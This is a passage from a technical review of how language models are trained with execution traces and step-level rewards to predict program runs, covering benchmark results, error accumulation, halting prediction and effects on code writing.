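Reinforcement learning improved reasoning in language, the style it rewarded, but had little effect on the other three styles. A third of the training data in this stage came from the fine-tuning mix, which probably helped CWM retain its skill with traces.

After enough reinforcement learning, CWM kept track of a short program run well enough in its own words, though this took more than twice as many tokens as writing a trace. This weakens the case that a model must write a trace to be accurate, although CWM did not get the same practice at writing traces.

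The traces in mid-training may also have improved reasoning in language. CWM's comparison can't show whether they did, because no version skipped the traces and then went through the same reinforcement learning. The Qwen models come closer to such a test, and their advantage of four to nine points after reinforcement learning suggests that execution data helps in training even if the model later answers in ordinary language. But the advantage was smaller for the larger model and might shrink further at CWM's size.

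### What an outcome reward misses

An outcome reward depends only on the final output. The following program shows how much can go wrong before it:

```
def f(n):
    a = n + 3
    b = a * 2
    c = b % 2      # remainder after dividing by 2
    return c
```

For the input 4, a is 7, b is 14 and c is 0. Suppose a model makes one attempt that gets every value right and another that writes b = 16 but still gets c = 0, because 16 is also even. An outcome reward scores both attempts the same. If the group contains only these two attempts, both have an advantage of zero, and the model gets no indication that 7 times 2 is not 16. The function returns 0 for every whole number, so a model could earn the reward every time without doing any of the arithmetic.

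Filtering training data by whether the final output is correct has the same weakness. *Self-Execution Simulation* includes an explanation of a function that finds the largest sum of neighboring numbers in a list. The explanation first describes a stored value as growing by 1 at each step, then as staying at 1. The first description is wrong, but the example passed the filter because its final output was correct.

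*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get intermediate values wrong by inserting print statements into CRUXEval programs and having models predict each printed value as well as the output. One of the models came from *CodeReasoner* (Tang and others, 2025), an earlier method that uses fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewards only the outcome, giving full marks for a correct answer and zero for anything else (*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

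| Model with 7 billion parameters | Final outputs right | Intermediate values right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner | 85.6% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning on printed values, then outcome reward | 84.5% | 66.3% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 91.6% | 80.7% |

CodeReasoner was not trained to predict printed values, so part of its gap may come from the unfamiliar format. The model in the second row was trained on this task, which makes it the fairer comparison, and its gap is still 18 points. Similarly, in the maze experiments, rewarding only correct paths made valid traces rarer.

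A white-box reward also gives credit for correct intermediate states, which the grader checks by running the program in an interpreter. Using an interpreter matters because language models are poor judges of program states. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether predicted values were right, it answered correctly only 72.6% of the time.

### ExecVerify: questions about the run

In ExecVerify, Tang and colleagues turn each trace into questions for the model. The model receives a program and an input, and must give the output and answer up to ten questions about what happens during execution.

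Some questions concern data flow. Whenever a line changes a variable, the model may have to give the variable's new value and type, in a form such as "14; int". Other questions concern control flow, the order in which lines run. After an "if", "for" or "while" line, or when the run jumps back to an earlier line, the model may have to identify the statement that runs next and copy it exactly. Questions can refer to a particular pass through a loop, such as the third time a line runs. Each program yields 7.8 questions on average, 4.6 about data flow and 3.2 about control flow.

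The reward combines the output with the answers:

R = 2 × [(1 − α) × R_output + α × R_white]

R_output is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 if wrong. R_white is the share of questions that the model answered correctly. α sets their relative weight, and the factor of 2 puts the total between 0 and 2. Tang and colleagues chose α = 0.5, which simplifies the formula to R = R_output + R_white.

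The program f has no branches or loops, so it yields three questions, one each for a, b and c. The first attempt earns 1 + 3/3 = 2. The second, with b = 16, earns 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67. Their average is about 1.83, so the first attempt now has a positive advantage and the second a negative one.

However, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training lowers the probability of everything in the second attempt, including the correct values of a and c. The reward also depends only on the answers, which the model can still reach through faulty reasoning.

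ExecVerify has two stages. In the first, which teaches execution, Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 30,000 examples of reasoning from the larger QwQ-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning on another 30,000 examples. In half of these, the model had to find an input that produces a given output. Several inputs may work, each with its own trace, so these examples had no white-box questions and the reward was either 2 or 0. The second stage trains the model to write code, and the reward is the share of unit tests passed. The final model averaged 57.1% across code-writing benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for a model that skipped the first stage. All the training ran on eight H100s.

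The table gives results after the first stage. REval, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a model can predict four things: whether a line runs, what a variable holds ("state"), which line runs next ("path"), and what the program outputs. The average covers these four tasks, both parts of CRUXEval, and output prediction on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | REval state | REval path | Average of seven |
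|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 66.0% | 51.7% | 49.7% | 60.8% |
| With outcome reward | 74.9% | 76.5% | 65.1% | 50.4% | 71.4% |
| With warm-up and outcome reward | 83.5% | 84.3% | 67.2% | 51.4% | 76.3% |
| With warm-up and white-box reward | 85.6% | 81.0% | 74.5% | 73.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 78.2% | 83.4% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 77.9% |

The full method beats a model of the same family with more than four times as many parameters. It also beats 7-billion-parameter models trained on the SemCoder and CodeI/O data, which average 63.2% and 60.1%. But most of the improvement over the starting model comes from the warm-up and the outcome reward. Replacing the outcome reward with the white-box one adds 4.5 points to the average, and over 90% of that gain comes from the state and path tests, whose questions are almost the same as those used in training. Output prediction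 on CRUXEval improves by only two points, and input prediction falls by three.

An ablation, which removes part of a method to see what it contributes, also supports this. When Tang and colleagues scored only the control-flow questions, the model reached 74.7% on path but 68.8% on state. Scoring only the data questions gave 75.7% on state but 54.6% on path. Scoring each kind of question mainly improves the matching skill. Changing α to 0.25 or 0.75 made almost no difference.

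The improvement extends beyond the kind of Python code in the training set. The model predicted outputs better than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in six other programming languages. On 241 Python tasks that rely on libraries, it scored 64.7%, compared with 56.0% for the starting model and 62.5% for the model trained with warm-up and outcome reward. The difference between the two trained models is about five tasks. Training also improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3 8B.

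### StepCodeReasoner: credit for each state

Wang and colleagues try to credit each predicted state separately. GPT-4o first inserts print statements, called anchors, after important assignments and before the function returns. Each anchor prints only a variable's name and value. An anchor can't go inside a loop, where it would print on every pass, so GPT-4o places it after the loop. The researchers exclude programs that print more than ten lines, and the training programs average 4.1 anchors.

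The model works through the anchors in order. For each one, it reasons in ordinary language and then writes the value it predicts. If the task is to find an input, the model must first choose one and then trace the program's execution to check it.

A correct value earns r = 1 and a wrong one earns r = 0. The algorithm, Bi-Level GRPO, uses these rewards in two ways. Between attempts, it compares predictions for the same anchor:

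A_between = (r − average r at this anchor) / standard deviation of r at this anchor

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary, and a tiny constant added to it prevents division by zero. Within an attempt, the algorithm gives a correct value more credit if the values after it are also correct:

A_within = r × (1 + average r at the later anchors)

At the last anchor, the average over later anchors counts as zero. The advantage of each prediction is then:

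A = A_between + 0.3 × A_within

The final output has a separate advantage, which compares it with the outputs of the other attempts. For the two attempts at f(4), with anchors after a, b and c, the numbers are:

| Predicted value | Correct | Between attempts | Within the attempt | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt: a = 7 | Yes | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| First attempt: b = 14 | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
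| First attempt: c = 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Second attempt: a = 7 | Yes | 0 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Second attempt: b = 16 | No | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second attempt: c = 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

Only the wrong value gets a negative number, and the corresponding correct value gets the largest positive one. The value a = 7 gets a slightly lower number in the second attempt because a mistake follows it, even though the mistake is unrelated to a.

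Checking values against the real run can also leave a correct step unrewarded. If the program's third line were `c = b + 1`, the second attempt would give 17 for `c`. This follows correctly from its value of 16 for `b`, but it would get no reward because the real value of `c` is 15. ExecVerify's data questions have the same limitation.

A correct final answer still receives much of the reward when the reasoning is faulty. Wang and colleagues give an example of an attempt that predicts three of six anchors wrongly, including the value the function is about to return, yet scores 1.48 out of 2 because its final answer is correct. Their claim that the method effectively eliminates right answers from faulty reasoning is therefore too strong. The trained model also still gets nearly a fifth of intermediate values wrong.

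They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on eight older Nvidia processors (A100s), using 17,332 examples for fine-tuning and 18,796 for reinforcement learning. Most of the programs came from CodeReasoner's data, which makes CodeReasoner a good baseline. The CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench scores in this table are averages of the scores for output prediction and input prediction.

| Model | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | REval |
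|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| CodeReasoner-7B | 86.0% | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| CodeReasoner-14B | 89.0% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| StepCodeReasoner-7B | 91.1% | 86.5% | 82.9% |

On REval, StepCodeReasoner's lead over CodeReasoner-7B is largest for state, where it scores 82.3% against 67.2%. For path, it scores 63.1%, below GPT-4o and below the 73.0% that Tang and colleagues report for ExecVerify. This makes sense, since an anchor shows a value but not which line runs next. A 14-billion-parameter version scored higher on all three benchmarks, with 93.2% on CRUXEval, 89.1% on LiveCodeBench and 85.6% on REval.

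The ablations again show larger gains for intermediate states than for outputs. The full method scored 91.6% on CRUXEval-O and 82.3% on intermediate states. The same fine-tuning with only an outcome reward gave 88.0% and 69.1%, and fine-tuning alone gave 77.0% and 58.2%. Differences of a few points deserve some caution, because Wang and colleagues report 84.5% on CRUXEval-O for the outcome-reward model in their comparison of intermediate values. They tested the credit within attempts separately by setting its weight to zero, but they compared only the rewards during training, which were slightly higher with the full method.

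The biggest qualification is that GPT-4o also inserted the anchors into the test programs, and its instructions allowed it to split complicated lines into simpler ones where an anchor required it. Rahmani's experiments with CWM showed that such splitting can make a program easier to emulate. When Wang and colleagues tested their model on the original programs without a written trace, it scored 84.8% on CRUXEval and 77.0% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below CodeReasoner-7B on both. The model kept most of its ability, but its lead over CodeReasoner-7B depended on the anchors and on writing out their values, which took about 470 tokens per answer compared with CodeReasoner's 310.

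## Testing whether a model can run programs, and where it fails

Researchers testing whether a model can emulate programs must choose which programs to use and how much of each run to check. Both choices greatly affect the score. In a benchmark from October 2026, the best model gave the correct output for 93% of programs with a short input, but with a longer input it gave the correct values of variables partway through the run only 65.5% of the time.

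### How much of the run to mark

The simplest test checks only the final output, as CRUXEval does. This works whether or not the model writes a trace. But a model can guess some outputs, especially if they are just true or false, and it can reach the right answer through a wrong trace.

CRUXEval also leaves out much of what makes programs hard to follow. Its functions are short, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues note that its creators deliberately excluded arithmetic. CWM had already reached 94.3% in 2025, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. An agent that can run code can solve the tasks without emulating the programs, so a test of emulation has to disable code execution. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), a newer benchmark for coding agents, GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks by running code, each within five minutes.

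A second kind of test covers selected moments of a program's run. REval, for example, has questions about lines, variables and paths. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* explains that REval also has a consistency score, which penalises a model for getting a later question right after failing an earlier one that leads up to it. If a model predicts the output correctly but gives the wrong value for the variable that the function returns, it probably guessed the output. *CoRE* (2026) tests an average of 4.1 intermediate values per problem. Language models write the questions from recorded traces, focusing on places where mistakes are likely, such as compound conditions and the end of a loop, and human experts check the questions.

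The most thorough test checks the whole trace, which shows where the first mistake happens and what kind it is. When Meta's team did this on CRUXEval, CWM wrote 96.9% of states and 96.5% of executed lines exactly right, so finding the next line was about as hard as finding the next state. Only 88.0% of its outputs were right. However, checking the whole trace wrongly penalizes a model that correctly skips steps.

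A test can compare each state the model predicts with the real run, as white-box rewards do, but this also marks down correct steps that follow from an earlier mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether each step correctly updates the model's own previous state, a measure it calls step accuracy. Comparison with the real run shows how much of the trace a user can trust, while step accuracy shows how often the model makes a new mistake.

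### Scores on longer runs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the October 2026 benchmark, tests whether models can predict a program's final output and its state at chosen points. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most of the programs are solutions to hard contest problems, and the rest are textbook algorithms and one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks.

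Each case has four tasks, based on a short input and a longer one. The model must predict the final output for each input. For the longer input, it must also predict the values of several variables at a set point inside a loop and again just after the loop ends. One program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a running count at each character. Its output is 9 for the short input of 5 characters and 251502 for the longer input of 1,002 characters. For the task inside the loop, the model must predict the values just before pass 502, when the count is 63250.

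The developers tested four models without tools, allowing one answer per task. They ran three of the models again with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Missing responses count as wrong in the table.

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short input | Output, longer input | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
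| GLM 5.3 | High | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best and worst reasoning models are only 11 points apart on short inputs, but 49 points apart on the state after the loop. Testing only short runs and final outputs would have made Qwen3.8 27B look nearly as good as the others.

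The amount of reasoning affects scores even more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% across all four tasks with high reasoning and 24.5% with minimal reasoning. We would expect this gap if a model needs to write out steps to follow a long program execution.

The model does worse on longer inputs, but it is less clear why. Across 2,397 comparisons of a shorter and a longer input to the same Python program, the model got only the shorter one right in 528 cases and only the longer one right in 147. A longer input can also bring larger numbers, different branches and a longer output. The state tasks also differ from the output tasks in several ways, since the model must give several values at once in a set format.

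On the NetworkX routine, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 tasks correctly, none of them about states, and the other models answered none correctly. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) also found low scores on code from whole projects. In its benchmark, SWE-FLUX, the median question concerns a run that executes nearly 4,000 lines and makes 603 function calls across seven files. The five models tested scored between 13% and 48% on questions about the program state during a single test.

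All these scores date quickly, and the stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.6 Sol may do better. However, the contest problems in the October benchmark are public, so models may have seen some of the programs in training.

### How errors multiply

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a run of T steps entirely right with probability p^T. Using the one-line dynamic scratchpad of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, a model predicted 96.3% of individual states correctly, and its successful CRUXEval runs took 8.3 steps on average. The formula gives 0.963^8.3 ≈ 73%, close to the measured accuracy of 73.3%.

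Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find how long a run a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds, s is 0.5, and the results are:

| Steps right | Longest run with even odds |
|---|---|
| 96.3% | 18 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |
| 99.995% | 13,863 steps |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can run a program for about ten times as many steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets it handle much longer programs, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. To have an even chance of completing the longest run that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report, 14,055 steps, a model would need an accuracy of about 99.995% per step.

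The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that one error doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Other results from the same experiments show how badly these assumptions can fail:

| Format | States right | Steps | Predicted runs right | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, one line | 96.3% | 8.3 | 73% | 73.3% |
| Dynamic, one bytecode instruction | 98.8% | 38.8 | 63% | 73.5% |
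| Full scratchpad | 86.4% | 10.8 | 21% | 75.5% |

The close match in the first row therefore seems partly due to luck. For the full scratchpad, the prediction is far too low because the errors are concentrated in about a quarter of the traces. If those traces are about as long as the others, more than half of their states must be wrong to bring the overall figure down to 86.4%. This would be expected if a wrong value early in a trace makes the states that depend on it wrong too.

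Steps also differ in difficulty. If the one-line model had got 96.3% of states right on MBPP, where its successful runs took about 74 steps, it would have completed only 6% of runs. It completed 73.1%, so the average MBPP step must have been much easier for it. The 14,055-step run is an extreme case because the counter program repeats the same few steps, so it doesn't show that the model would get 99.995% of steps right in a more varied program.

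If a model has a constant error rate per step and completes 77% of runs of a certain length, it should complete 0.77² ≈ 59% of runs twice as long, which more than doubles the odds of an error. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the October 2026 benchmark, compared Python programs within the same task and found that the odds rose by only about 5% for each doubling in length. The data were consistent with no rise at all. The comparison is between different programs, so other differences may hide an effect of length. But the models may also have recognised a familiar algorithm or found a formula for the result instead of following the run step by step.

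Errors can also become more likely as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total, then give the new total, without any reasoning in between. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

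To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers, varying how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text does some harm. The more errors they added, the lower accuracy fell. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more. Larger models showed the effect too, but models that reason before answering did not.

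Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These 2025 models were keeping a running total, which is easier than running most programs because the numbers can be added in any order.

### What CWM gets wrong

Rahmani used CWM's full traces to examine its errors more closely. Some failures come from running out of tokens. Some programs take many steps, such as those with nested loops or those that go through a long text character by character. In other cases, CWM gets stuck. One CRUXEval function inserts items into a list while looping over a copy of part of that list. The real program ends after three passes because the copy doesn't grow, but CWM's trace never reached the end, perhaps because it followed the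 growing list instead.

Text accounts for a disproportionate share of CWM's wrong answers. On CRUXEval, 46% of the correct outputs are strings, but strings make up 73% of CWM's wrong outputs. On HumanEval, the figures are 17% and 44%. CWM made mistakes with common string methods such as `swapcase`, which swaps uppercase and lowercase letters, and `rstrip`, which removes certain characters from the end of a string.

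To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani had CWM run chains of simple functions, each applied to the result of the one before. The chains themselves had no loops or branches. For seven types of data other than strings, including numbers, lists and sets, CWM got every chain of five functions right. For strings, Rahmani selected 15 functions that CWM could nearly always run correctly on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, and built chains from them. The second column shows the accuracy expected if errors were independent.

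| String functions in the chain | Predicted | Measured | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% | 63% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% | 43% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% | 28% |

Rahmani's explanation is tokenisation. Splitting "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs should return "a", an empty string and "b", but CWM gave "a", "-" and "b". The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone, but the tokeniser groups them differently inside "a-.-.b", so that token never appears there. In a chain of functions, each one changes the text and its tokens, so the next may receive characters grouped in ways the model handles less well.

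This explanation is plausible and agrees with what Armengol-Estapé and colleagues saw in their own models, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The functions for the other data types were much easier. Several of the true-or-false functions return their input unchanged, and a chain of five functions may only add 1 to a set a few times. Some string functions repeat the text or put a separator between all its letters, so later functions in a chain may have to work on much longer text than the short inputs CWM had managed before. The experiment also used only ten chains per type.

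The last column of the table shows the effect of rewriting the failed programs to handle some string operations one character at a time. The small gain is only weak evidence that tokenisation isn't the whole problem, because the rewriting covered only a few operations, such as finding or replacing a single character. A better test would be to train a similar model that reads single characters or bytes, which Rahmani suggests but did not do.

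Rahmani's last experiment tests long runs, using programs that rearrange the values of five variables. They resemble the swapping program used earlier to explain the limits of a single forward pass, but each line reassigns all five variables at once. The programs have between 8 and 128 lines, with no loops or branches. CWM's accuracy fell sharply as the programs grew longer and collapsed beyond 64 lines. GPT-5, which had to give the final values without an explanation, was also less accurate on longer programs.

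Before each state, CWM has to write the line that the program executes, and its main mistake was that it often wrote the wrong line. In one example with three variables, the next line was `a, b, c = b, a, c`, but CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`. It updated the variables correctly for the line it had written, but that line was wrong, and so was every later state. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and CWM had to predict only the states, CWM got 90% of the 128-line programs right. If errors were independent, that would mean about 99.9% accuracy per line.

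In these programs, the next line is always the one below, so CWM only had to copy it. It apparently lost its place among many similar lines. Ordinary software could prevent this by supplying the next line. In a program with branches, however, the next line depends on the variables, so the software would have to do part of the interpreter's work by evaluating each condition using the model's predicted state.

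### Programs longer than those in training

A model may fail on long programs because it never saw any in training. Researchers have tried to overcome this by changing the network or how the model writes its steps.

Beck and colleagues count neural programmer-interpreters, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015, among the early attempts to learn an interpreter. But like the maze models, these networks learn particular algorithms and do not read programs. They learn a procedure such as addition from examples of its steps, including which smaller procedure to call next. In 2017, Cai, Shin and Song added recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on a smaller part of the problem, so that a long input becomes a series of small problems like those in training.

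Bieber, Sutton and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Execute Programs with Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Networks*, built a network that does read programs. An interpreter has an instruction pointer, which marks the line it will execute next. Their network has a soft version that spreads its attention over several lines. If p(t, n) is the share on line n at step t, then:

p(t, n) = sum over m of p(t − 1, m) × b(t, m, n)

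Here m is each line that can lead directly to line n, and b is the share that moves from m to n. If the pointer is entirely on an "if" line and the network gives a 90% probability that the condition holds, 90% of the pointer moves to the first line of the branch for a true condition and 10% moves to the alternative. The network also keeps a separate hidden state for each line and mixes these states in proportion to the shares. Ordinary training methods can adjust the shares because they change smoothly, but would not work if the pointer jumped from one line to another.

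The researchers trained this network on 5 million generated Python programs of up to 10 lines and tested it on programs of 20 to 100 lines. The programs contain loops and conditions, and they add to, subtract from and multiply one main variable. The network must predict the last three digits of that variable's final value.

| Network | Accuracy on longer programs |
|---|---|
| Instruction-pointer network | 62.1% |
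| Same, with an ordinary network's way of executing lines | 50.7% |
| LSTM reading the program line by line | 32.0% |
| Instruction-pointer network without the pointer | 28.1% |
| Ordinary graph network | 16.0% |
| LSTM that receives the true order of lines | 66.4% |

Removing the pointer hurt performance more than changing how the network executes a line. As with CWM, much of the difficulty was keeping track of the current position in the program.

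Bieber and colleagues gave the network too few steps to follow most runs in full, so it had to find shortcuts. In one program, it got the right result by going through the body of a loop once, although the real run goes through it seven times. These shortcuts held up better on longer programs than the other networks' methods did. However, the programs were very simple, and the tests increased only their length, not the size of the numbers in them.

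*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) changes the scratchpad instead. At each step, a transformer copies the current state with one small, local edit, much as a Turing machine alters one cell of its tape. The steps stay this simple however long the run has been. The paper reports correct results on several tasks, including addition and multiplication, for inputs longer than those in training. Like a full scratchpad, this method uses a lot of tokens.

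### Predicting whether a program ends

Some questions about a program have no answer in any single trace. This function ends for some inputs and runs forever for others:

```
def f(n):
    while n != 0:
        n -= 2
```

For the input 4, n goes to 2 and then 0, and the loop ends. For the input 3, n goes to 1, −1, −3 and so on. A model that only emulates the run would keep writing states until it ran out of tokens. To answer the question, it has to infer that n has passed zero and will never equal it. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it ends (the undecidability of the halting problem), but many individual programs are easy to decide.

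Meta's team tested CWM on this with HaltEval-prelim, a set of 230 small Python programs translated from C. Half of them always end. For the other half, the model must give an input that makes the program run forever, which counts as correct if the program is still running after five seconds. A model that always answers "ends" would score 50%.

| How the model answers | CWM | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
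| At once | 37% | 49% |
| With a prompt to think step by step | 55% | 68% |
| In its trained reasoning mode | 94% | 94% |

Qwen3-32B has the same number of parameters as CWM but was not built as a code world model. It did as well as CWM with full reasoning and better without it. Training to write traces therefore gave CWM no visible advantage on this test, although the two models differ in many other ways, and the programs may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

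Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, used a harder test, the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of a 2025 competition for verification software. A correct "ends" earns two points. A correct "never ends" earns one point, but only with a valid proof. The proof is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can repeat forever, and a checking program verifies it. A model loses 16 points for saying that a program never ends when it does, and 32 for the opposite mistake. An answer of "unknown" scores zero.

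The researchers therefore drew ten answers from each model and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the verdicts agreed. This greatly raised the scores of weaker models, with Qwen3-32B's going from 225 to 2,895. In the table, F1 measures how well single answers identify programs that never end, with 1 as a perfect score. The last column is the share of correct "never ends" verdicts that came with a valid proof.

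| Model | Competition score | F1 | Valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 0.49 | 27.3% |

The 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON, but they used far more computation than the competition allows. CWM did slightly better than Qwen3-32B, though both were well behind GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

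Even those two gave a valid proof for only about two in five of the endless programs they identified. Most of the rejected proofs had the right format but described a cycle that the checking program did not accept. All the models scored lower on longer programs. GPT-5 made almost no errors on loops and recursion, and most of its mistakes were on programs that do several things at once.

Part of the difficulty is the format of the proof. Sultan and colleagues also asked models for a simple condition that describes every input on which a program runs forever, such as "n is odd or negative" for the function above. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition 87% of the time, compared with 80% for a valid graph. On another 40 programs, whose conditions involve products and squares, it was right 76.7% of the time. When it failed on these, it had usually left out some of the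 inputs or forgotten a check that the program makes before the loop begins.

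## Whether it improves writing and repairing code

The evidence is mixed on whether learning to follow a program's run makes a model better at writing and repairing code. It might be expected to help, because programmers often work out what a line will do before they write it, and they find bugs by comparing what a program does with what it should do. In the best-controlled tests, adding traces to the training data has had little effect on code writing. Rewards for correct intermediate states have led to modest gains in code writing, and models repair more bugs when they are given a real trace.

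### Traces in mid-training

Meta's team ran the cleanest test while choosing the training data for CWM. It pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, then continued training copies of it on different mixes of data, for a trillion tokens each. Every copy then had the same kind of fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, so differences between the copies should come from the data mixes.

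The mixes differed in whether they included pull requests (changes that developers propose to a project on GitHub), execution traces and records of software agents at work. *CWM* reports these scores:

| Added data | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
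| Pull requests, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces greatly improved output prediction and helped somewhat with finding inputs, but it did not help the model fix bugs in real projects. The SWE-bench score fell by 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. Chance alone can easily move a score by two points on a test of this size, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. But a finer measure, the average negative log-likelihood each model assigned to the tokens of the correct fixes, also showed little benefit. Adding pull requests lowered it from 0.64 to 0.55, while adding traces lowered it only to 0.54.

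Agent records raised the SWE-bench score by 3.7 points, or about 18 problems. They show a model reading files, editing code and running tests, which is what the benchmark requires. Similar data also helped the full-size CWM. Before reinforcement learning, it could hardly fix any bugs because it kept making format errors. The team collected successful attempts from trial runs of reinforcement learning and added them to the fine-tuning data. Over successive rounds, this raised the fine-tuned model's score from 30% to 37% and then 43%.

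No version was trained on agent records without traces, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the traces helped the model learn from those records. It also doesn't rule out a benefit that appears only after reinforcement learning or in a larger model.

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of CodeAlchemy's synthetic data, once with the execution traces and once without.

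| Test | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval-O | 40.8% | 38.5% |
| CRUXEval-I | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| HumanEval | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| MBPP | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Code writing in C++ | 40.9% | 37.6% |
| Code writing in JavaScript | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Code writing in Java | 32.6% | 21.6% |
| Code writing in Go | 53.6% | 17.8% |

The largest gains are hard to interpret. On MBPP, much of CodeAlchemy's data lowers scores because the model that rewrote the files changed function names to Python's standard style, while MBPP's tests call functions by their original, often non-standard names. Mixing in traces may simply have made the trained model less likely to use the standard style. The Go score is just as unstable, since training on ordinary code alone gave 74.7%. The score on HumanEval, which gives the model the function's name, fell by 2.5 points, or about four problems.

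Traces are also a poor substitute for other code data. After 10 billion tokens of traces alone, the model scored 18.9% on HumanEval and 0.8% on MBPP. The same amount of training on programming questions and answers gave 42.7% and 34.7%.

### Traces in fine-tuning

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested transfer by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of coding examples. In each of the other versions below, execution data made up 10% of the training mix. The models did not write traces during the tests.

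| Added data | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 42.9% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Outputs only | 41.8% | 41.1% | 56.7% | 23.8% |
| Inputs only | 34.8% | 43.8% | 51.8% | 52.3% |
| Compact scratchpad | 38.8% | 41.8% | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| Dynamic scratchpad, one line | 38.0% | 39.8% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| Dynamic scratchpad, up to 10 lines | 38.8% | 39.4% | 56.1% | 51.4% |

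The compact scratchpad did best on code writing, but it gained only three problems on HumanEval and four on MBPP. The gains were smaller when traces made up 5% of the mix instead of 10%. Training on outputs alone more than halved the MBPP score for a single attempt. The share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts fell only from 80.7% to 79.1%, so the model could still write the programs but did so less reliably.

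Models trained to predict outputs got slightly worse at finding inputs, and the model trained to find inputs got worse at predicting outputs. This is surprising if the training teaches a general understanding of what code does, because both tasks depend on the same rules of Python. However, training on traces improved input prediction by 5.7 points in Meta's larger experiment, so the amount of training may matter.

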